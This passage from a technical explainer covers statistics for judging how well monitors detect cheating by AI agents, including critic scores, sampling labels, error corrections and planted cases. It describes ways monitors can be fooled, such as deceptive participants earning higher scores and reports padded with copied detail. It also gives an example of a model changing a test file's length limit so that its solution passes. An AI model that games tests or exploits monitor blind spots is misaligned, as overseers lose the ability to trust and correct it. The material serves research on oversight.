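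The scores were also only weakly related to whether answers were correct. The correlation was 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with the largest, compared with 0.24 for a judge of the same size as the largest expert. One likely reason is that the final answer has little effect on the score, which depends on every word of a response. The responses included the participants' reasoning and were typically 300 to 1,000 words long. When scores were averaged over whole subjects, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

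The method can also reward deception if enough participants are deceptive. When two or three of four participants were told to deceive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A 360-million-parameter expert still gave honest participants higher scores when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were. This resembles the problem of monitors with shared errors, since answers from copies of a model with the same deceptive instructions can help predict each other. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing several on a few tasks with known answers.

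### Comparing estimates with human data

These experiments show whether scores separate good responses from bad ones, but not whether a language model can estimate shared information accurately. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, test this with data that allow them to calculate the true values. In one dataset, people saw a word and gave the first word that came to mind. After "shove", 94% said "push", which made up 0.05% of responses to all words. The *pointwise mutual information*, the contribution of this one pair, is therefore

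ln(0.94/0.0005) = 7.5 nats

The other two datasets contain people's judgements of the emotion in Reddit comments and of whether one sentence follows from another.

To estimate the first probability, the researchers show the language model a short list of the response and some alternatives, and ask it to divide 100% among them. This overstates the probability if the list leaves out many plausible responses. Suppose the response has a true probability of 10% and the four alternatives have 5% between them. A model that can choose only from the list should give the response 10/15, or 67%. PromptNCE adds an "other" option, which should receive the remaining 85% and leave the response with 10%.

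Woodrow and Piech measured the rank correlation between these estimates and the human values. With Claude Sonnet 4, adding the "other" option raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.45 for word associations, where the list covered a tiny fraction of possible responses. The option made no difference for the sentence task, which has only three possible answers.

Calculating the information also requires each response's base rate, which a model has to guess from a few examples. PromptNCE's complete estimates of pointwise mutual information correlated with the human values at 0.70 for word associations, 0.57 for emotions and 0.78 for sentences. Using the true base rates raised the first two correlations to 0.88 and 0.65. But 0.88 is little evidence of how well the model understands word associations, because ranking the pairs by base rate alone gives 0.86.

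Repeating the questions would not remove the errors. In ten runs on 50 word pairs, the model's rankings of how likely each response was correlated at 0.86 on average with each other, but only at about 0.43 with the human data. A developer can therefore use these estimates to rank pairs roughly, but not as measurements in bits. The estimates are also not guaranteed to be lower bounds, whereas the critic's score is a lower bound however poor the critic is.

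Woodrow and Piech also tried the method on summaries of what 100 programming students understood. They checked how well each summary identified a student's code among other students' code. PromptNCE scored a teacher's summary above a generic one in 88.0% of comparisons when the code came from the period the summary described, and in 73.5% when the code came from later. GEM with an 8-billion-parameter model scored the teacher's summary higher in only 27% and 18% of comparisons, so it usually favored the generic one. This is an easy test, because the generic summary could describe any student. The researchers leave the harder task of ranking several plausible summaries to future work.

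### Shared information is not the same as quality

The same-source critic rewards a response for details that identify its source, whether or not those details matter. Robertson and Koyejo's average scores for four kinds of news summary illustrate this:

| Summary | Critic | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Written by a person | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
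| Hints at an invented conspiracy | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Alters facts | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The critic was much better than either judge at recognising the value of the human summaries, but it scored the conspiracy summaries almost as highly. A summary can keep the article's facts and add false claims, and the critic may match it to the article by those facts alone. Length may also matter, since the faithful summaries averaged 106 words and the human ones 43. On paper reviews, the critic gave 0.90 to faithful reviews, 0.89 to reviews that misreported the results and 0.82 to the actual human reviews.

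A later test with newer models found the same weakness. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the critic on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers. They degraded responses, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and counted the tests in which the score did not fall significantly. They also tried to inflate scores without adding content, by padding, rephrasing or changing the tone, and counted the tests in which the score rose significantly. Four of the datasets included human ratings.

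| Method | Degradations missed, of 37 | Successful manipulations, of 30 | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source critic | 15 | 0 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Critic that checks single claims | 3 | 0 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| GEM | 5 | 7 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Four direct judges | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 | 0.21 to 0.63 |

The same-source critic resisted every manipulation, but a score that never changed would do the same. The critic missed 15 degradations, which suggests that insensitivity explains part of its resistance. In two of the three review datasets, reversing a review's verdict, for example from "accept" to "reject", had almost no effect on the critic's score. The reversed review still described the same paper. Similarly, if a monitor writes reports, changing "the agent cheated" to "the agent did not cheat" might barely change its grade.

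The critic that checks single claims largely avoids this problem. It splits the reference into claims and checks whether the response supports each one, then does the same with references about other sources. If a response supports six of eight claims in its own reference and one of ten in the unrelated ones, it scores 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. A reversed verdict contradicts some of the claims, and this critic's score fell significantly in all three review datasets. Direct judges agreed best with human ratings but were easy to manipulate.

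The data processing inequality does not guarantee that the critics are robust to other manipulations. Xu and colleagues show that if a method's average score is always within ε of the true shared information, no manipulation covered by the inequality can raise the average by more than 2ε. But the average score must also stay within ε on manipulated texts, including kinds that are new to the critic. Xu and colleagues recommend testing with an adversary that searches for ways to raise the score, because they tested only manipulations fixed in advance.

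The inequality also covers only changes that a writer makes without going back to the source. A monitor that returns to the transcript and copies out more file names adds information that other reports may share. No report based on a transcript can share more information with another report than the transcript does. A monitor that copied out the whole transcript would therefore score as high as any monitor could, although it would tell the developer nothing new.

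Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test agents that deliberately add overlap, and that such agents could raise their scores while becoming less useful. They note that their score measures "information shared with peers, not correctness", and recommend using it alongside expert judgement. A reviewer who describes a real flaw that all the others missed may not score any higher for it.

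A developer can make the score more relevant by choosing harder shuffled pairs. If both transcripts in a shuffled pair come from the same coding task, the critic cannot use the task alone to tell the pair from a real one. The developer can also remove everything from the reports except claims about cheating. If those claims are related only through whether the agent cheated, the score should be at most about 0.02 at a base rate of 1%. Detecting a score that small would take tens of thousands of pairs, and the result would still not show whether the claims were true.

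## Adding a small labelled sample

Two monitors can agree on every transcript and both be wrong. With a few hundred true labels, the developer can detect this by counting a monitor's errors directly. How much the developer learns depends heavily on which transcripts people label.

### Choosing which transcripts to label

Suppose the developer in the running case can pay people to read 200 of the 10,000 transcripts. A random sample of 200 would contain about two cases of cheating, which is too few to estimate a true positive rate. There is a 13% chance it would contain none.

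It is better to sample flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. The 585 flagged transcripts contain 90 of the 100 real cases, so a sample of 100 should include about 15. The other 100 labels go to a sample of the 9,415 unflagged transcripts, which will most likely include no real cases, since only about one in 940 contains cheating.

Flagged transcripts make up half of this sample but only 5.85% of the traffic, so the developer has to weight the results. Each labelled flagged transcript represents 585/100 = 5.85 transcripts, and each labelled unflagged one represents 94.15. Fifteen cases among the labelled flagged transcripts and none among the unflagged ones therefore give an estimate of about 88 caught cases (15 × 5.85) and no missed ones.

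To get intervals, the developer first works out which shares of cheating are compatible with these labels. Finding 15 in 100 is compatible with a share of 8% to 25%, and finding none in 100 with a share of up to 3.6%. Combining the extremes of these ranges gives cautious 95% intervals. The last column applies the same method to M1 from the three-monitor example, which flagged 2,400 of 10,000 transcripts when 20% contained cheating.

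| | Running case | M1, 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating among 100 flagged labels | 15 | 67 |
| Cheating among 100 unflagged labels | 0 | 5 |
| Base rate | 0.9% (0.5–4.9%) | 20% (14–28%) |
| True positive rate | 100% (12–100%) | 81% (59–95%) |
| False positive rate | 5.0% (4.5–5.6%) | 9.9% (6.9–13.8%) |
| I(T;M), bits | 0.037 (0.002–0.062) | 0.28 (0.12–0.45) |

Two hundred labels give a usable grade at a 20% base rate. At 1%, they give a good estimate of the false positive rate but barely constrain the true positive rate, because 3.6% of the unflagged transcripts would be 341 missed cases. If one of the labelled unflagged transcripts had been positive, the estimated true positive rate would have been 48% instead of 100%. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor missed fewer than 100 cases, the developer would need to label about 280 unflagged transcripts and find no positives.

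A second monitor can help find the missed cases. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag about 479 of the 9,415 transcripts that the first monitor passed, including nine of the ten missed cases. Labelling a hundred of those 479 should reveal about two of the missed cases. The developer would still have to sample the transcripts that neither monitor flagged, in case both monitors miss the same kind of cheating.

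Separate sampling estimates the base rate more precisely than random sampling. In the running example, its standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a random sample of 200. A random sample would need about 700 labels to do as well.

### Correcting an alarm rate for known errors

A developer who knows a monitor's error rates can use them to estimate the base rate in later batches. In 1978, the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen proposed solving the alarm-rate equation for the base rate:

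p = (r − f)/(a − f) = (r − f)/J

In the running case, this correction turns an alarm rate of 5.85% into an estimated cheating rate of (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1%. When cheating is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate f. If the developer believed f was 4%, the estimate would be 2.2%, and at 6% it would be slightly negative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language models that grade answers. They give its variance as approximately

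[ r(1−r)/N + (1−p)² f(1−f)/m₀ + p² a(1−a)/m₁ ] / J²

where N is the number of unlabelled transcripts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and cheating transcripts used to estimate the error rates. With 100 of each, the standard error in the running case is 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the base rate itself. Uncertainty about the false positive rate accounts for 99% of the variance. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels, which would put about 184 of the 200 on harmless transcripts. This lowers the standard error only to 1.9 points. Reaching half a point would take about 3,700 harmless labels.

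Dividing by J makes the correction unstable for weak monitors. A one-point error in the alarm rate changes the estimate by 1.2 points if J is 0.85 and by 10 points if J is 0.1. When J is zero, the alarm rate is the same at every base rate, so it can't be used to estimate the base rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can make an estimate worse when error rates measured on one model do not hold for another. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was right. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval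 from 19 to 49. The uncorrected verdicts put it 13 points behind.

On mathematics questions, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction produced a clear gap of 9 points. Fiedler therefore treats a stable J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates between models. Fiedler asks anyone who reports corrected results to publish both error rates, J, and the difference in J between models, all with intervals, and to say where the labels came from.

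Sometimes the developer only needs to know whether a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses labels to estimate the judge's error rates, then builds a hypothesis test, corrected for those errors, from the judge's verdicts on a large unlabelled set. The test controls the chance of a wrong conclusion in finite samples.

### When a monitor saves labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines labels and verdicts without estimating the two error rates separately. It takes the alarm rate on unlabelled transcripts and adds the average difference between truth and verdict on labelled ones. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the labels and uses the monitor only to adjust them:

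estimate = average label + λ × (alarm rate on unlabelled − alarm rate on labelled)

The weight λ is chosen to minimise the variance. As Fiedler points out, λ goes to zero as J does, so with a useless monitor the method uses only the labels. In the biology example, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

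This advantage depends on the labelled transcripts having the same base rate as the rest. Suppose the labels come from a batch in which 20% of transcripts contain cheating, and the developer applies them to the running case. The monitor flags 22% of the labelled batch, two percentage points more than the true rate, so PPI subtracts two points from the new alarm rate of 5.85% and estimates a base rate of 3.85%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer, 1%, because it assumes only that the error rates have stayed the same. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and prefer their method for this reason.

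The number of labels a monitor saves depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the truth. With unlimited unlabelled transcripts, using PPI++ with n random labels gives an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would give alone.

| Monitor | Base rate | ρ | What 200 random labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A (the running case) | 1% | 0.36 | 230 |
| Monitor B | 1% | 0.64 | 341 |
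| M1 | 20% | 0.66 | 351 |
| Balanced example | 50% | 0.80 | 556 |

Monitors A and B provide almost the same mutual information, but B is much better for estimating the base rate because most of its flags are right. With A, the gain is small, and the developer would do much better to sample flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. These gains apply only to the base rate, and estimating a true positive rate still requires labelled cases of cheating.

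Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the judge's bias can save more than half the labels. A similar limit applies to monitors for cheating, because

ρ² = J × (share of flags that are right − share of unflagged transcripts that contain cheating)

Since J cannot exceed 1, ρ² cannot exceed the share of flags that are right. If at most half the flags are right, using them alongside the labels can make each label at most twice as informative as it would be alone. This limit will apply to most monitors for rare misconduct.

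In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above a factor of two, and only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. They also show that even if a judge agrees with the truth on 99% of answers for every model, ranking models by its raw verdicts could reverse the order of two models whose real scores differ by nearly two percentage points.

Using a judge can make the estimate worse. With a fixed number of labels, the developer could estimate the base rate from the labels alone or use them to calibrate a Rogan–Gladen correction to the judge's results. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction has the lower variance. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of case, it needs an accuracy of at least 85%, even when the base rate is 50%. A judge with 95% accuracy helps only at base rates between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on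 Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Boundedly bad judges

Error rates estimated from few labels can be far from the truth. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to prevent this by setting limits on the estimated error rates. Their method needs a small set of cases with both human labels and a judge's verdicts, and a much larger set with verdicts only. It estimates the base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate by finding the values that make all these data most probable, while keeping the error rates within the limits.

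The method sets the limits by using the labelled cases to calculate a 75% credible interval for each error rate, a range that should contain the true rate with 75% probability. For example, if a judge caught nine of ten labelled failures, the estimate of its true positive rate would be restricted to between 71% and 94%. More labels make the intervals narrower. The limits reduce random variation but bias the estimate when the true rate is outside them, which will often happen with 75% intervals.

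Shen and colleagues compared the method with other methods, including PPI++ and the same calculation without limits. On a set of toxic comments and a set of possibly unsafe chatbot answers, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A second version divides the cases into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to 23% on the comments and just over 30% on the chatbot answers, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

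The results for rare failures are much less encouraging. In one simulation, the base rate was 1%, the judge had a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and there were 100 labelled cases and 10,000 unlabelled ones. The mean squared error was 0.006, or a typical error of nearly 8 percentage points, compared with 1 point from the 100 labels alone. The average estimate was 1.8%, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the error. At a base rate of 2%, the typical error was only 1.2 points, slightly better than with labels alone. A developer looking for misconduct that occurs in one transcript in a hundred should therefore not rely on this method with so few labels.

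Their theory also shows that the limit on the false positive rate matters most when the base rate, p, is low. A small mistake in the assumed false positive rate biases the estimate (1−p)/p times as much as an equal mistake in the true positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, that is 99 times as much.

### What unlabelled data cannot fix

Verdicts from several monitors can give error rates without any labels if the monitors' errors are independent. When they are not, labelling transcripts helps much more than collecting additional unlabelled ones. In the example where M2 and M3 shared errors, the formula gave M1 an error rate of 22% when the true rate was 10%. Millions more unlabelled transcripts would only make the developer more confident in the 22% figure. An estimate from a random sample of labelled transcripts does not have this 12-point bias, and its typical error falls below 12 points with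 seven transcripts.

Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, analyse this problem for a model that combines several noisy sources to infer the true label. It estimates each source's accuracy with the same three-way formula, then combines the sources as if they were independent. They split the model's expected error into four parts:

- uncertainty about the truth that would remain even with a perfect model
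- sampling noise in how often each combination of outputs occurs
- error from treating dependent sources as independent when combining them
- error in the estimated accuracies

Adding labels does not remove the third part, because the model still combines the sources wrongly, but it does shrink the fourth part towards zero. Without labels, the fourth part levels off at a positive value proportional to d/m, where m is the number of sources and d is the number of dependent pairs that the model ignores. If there are no such pairs, a labelled case is worth a fixed number of unlabelled ones. Otherwise, its relative value keeps rising as unlabelled data accumulate, because each further unlabelled case adds less.

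Chen and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which is to estimate a source's accuracy with every possible pair of other sources and take the median. If only a few pairs share errors, most of these estimates are sound and so is the median. On a real dataset, the F1 score was 64.8 without labels, 68.1 with the median correction and 71.8 with the same number of labelled cases, so the correction closed just under half the gap. It would probably help less with language models, since the nine judges in Kohli's tests shared errors widely.

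### Labels that may be wrong

All these calculations rely on the labels being correct, but people make mistakes, and when cheating is rare, even a low rate of mistakes can badly distort the results. Suppose readers recognise all cheating but also mislabel 1% of harmless transcripts as cheating. In the running case, they would label 199 of the 10,000 transcripts as cheating, 99 of them wrongly. If the monitor's errors were unrelated to the readers', it would flag 90 of the real cases and about 5 of the mislabelled ones. Its true positive rate would appear to be 95/199, or 48%, instead of 90%. If the same 99 harmless transcripts misled both the monitor and the readers, the rate would appear to be 95%.

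Weighting makes this worse because each wrong label among the 100 unflagged transcripts adds 94 nonexistent missed cases to the estimate. A reader with a 1% error rate has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake, so it makes sense to have a second person check every positive label in that group without seeing the monitor's verdict or the first label.

Automatic labels can also be wrong. One of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations gives an agent coding tasks with length limits that are supposed to be impossible to meet, and labels any run that passes the task's tests as cheating. The limit is a fraction of the length of a reference solution, which may not be the shortest possible. In one task, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a valid solution with 93.

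Other cases depend on what counts as cheating. The same model, given a limit of 20 characters, concluded that the limit must be a mistake, changed it to 2,000 in the test file and solved the problem. Some people would call this cheating, and others a reasonable reading of a faulty instruction. Counting only the runs with no good justification as cheating raised a monitor's score by about 17 percentage points on the tasks with length limits, although the monitor's verdicts did not change.

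More labels will not settle this kind of disagreement. The developer can write a rule for what counts as cheating before anyone starts reading, let readers mark cases as unclear, and calculate the error rates twice, counting the unclear cases first as cheating and then as harmless. If the two results differ greatly, the developer needs to clarify the definition of cheating before working on the monitor.

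### Planted cases

The developer can plant known cases of cheating in ordinary traffic instead of searching for rare real ones. They can then follow the planted cases through later filters and human review to see how many reach someone who can act.

Planted cheating may be easier to detect than real cheating, which is also a problem with the contrived transcripts in the two-population method. If the monitor in the running case caught 90% of planted cases but only 50% of real ones, the Rogan–Gladen correction using the 90% figure would give a base rate of 0.53% instead of the true 1%.

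Error rates can also differ between models, as they did in Fiedler's biology test, so planted cases taken from an older model's transcripts may be a poor guide to a new model's behaviour.

If the monitor gives scores, the developer can compare its scores on planted cases with those on real cases that people have confirmed. Much higher scores on the planted cases would suggest that they are too easy. Similar scores are only weak reassurance if the monitor found the real cases, because the comparison then leaves out the ones it missed. Confirmed cases from other sources, such as staff reports or random reading, allow a fairer comparison, even if there are only a few.
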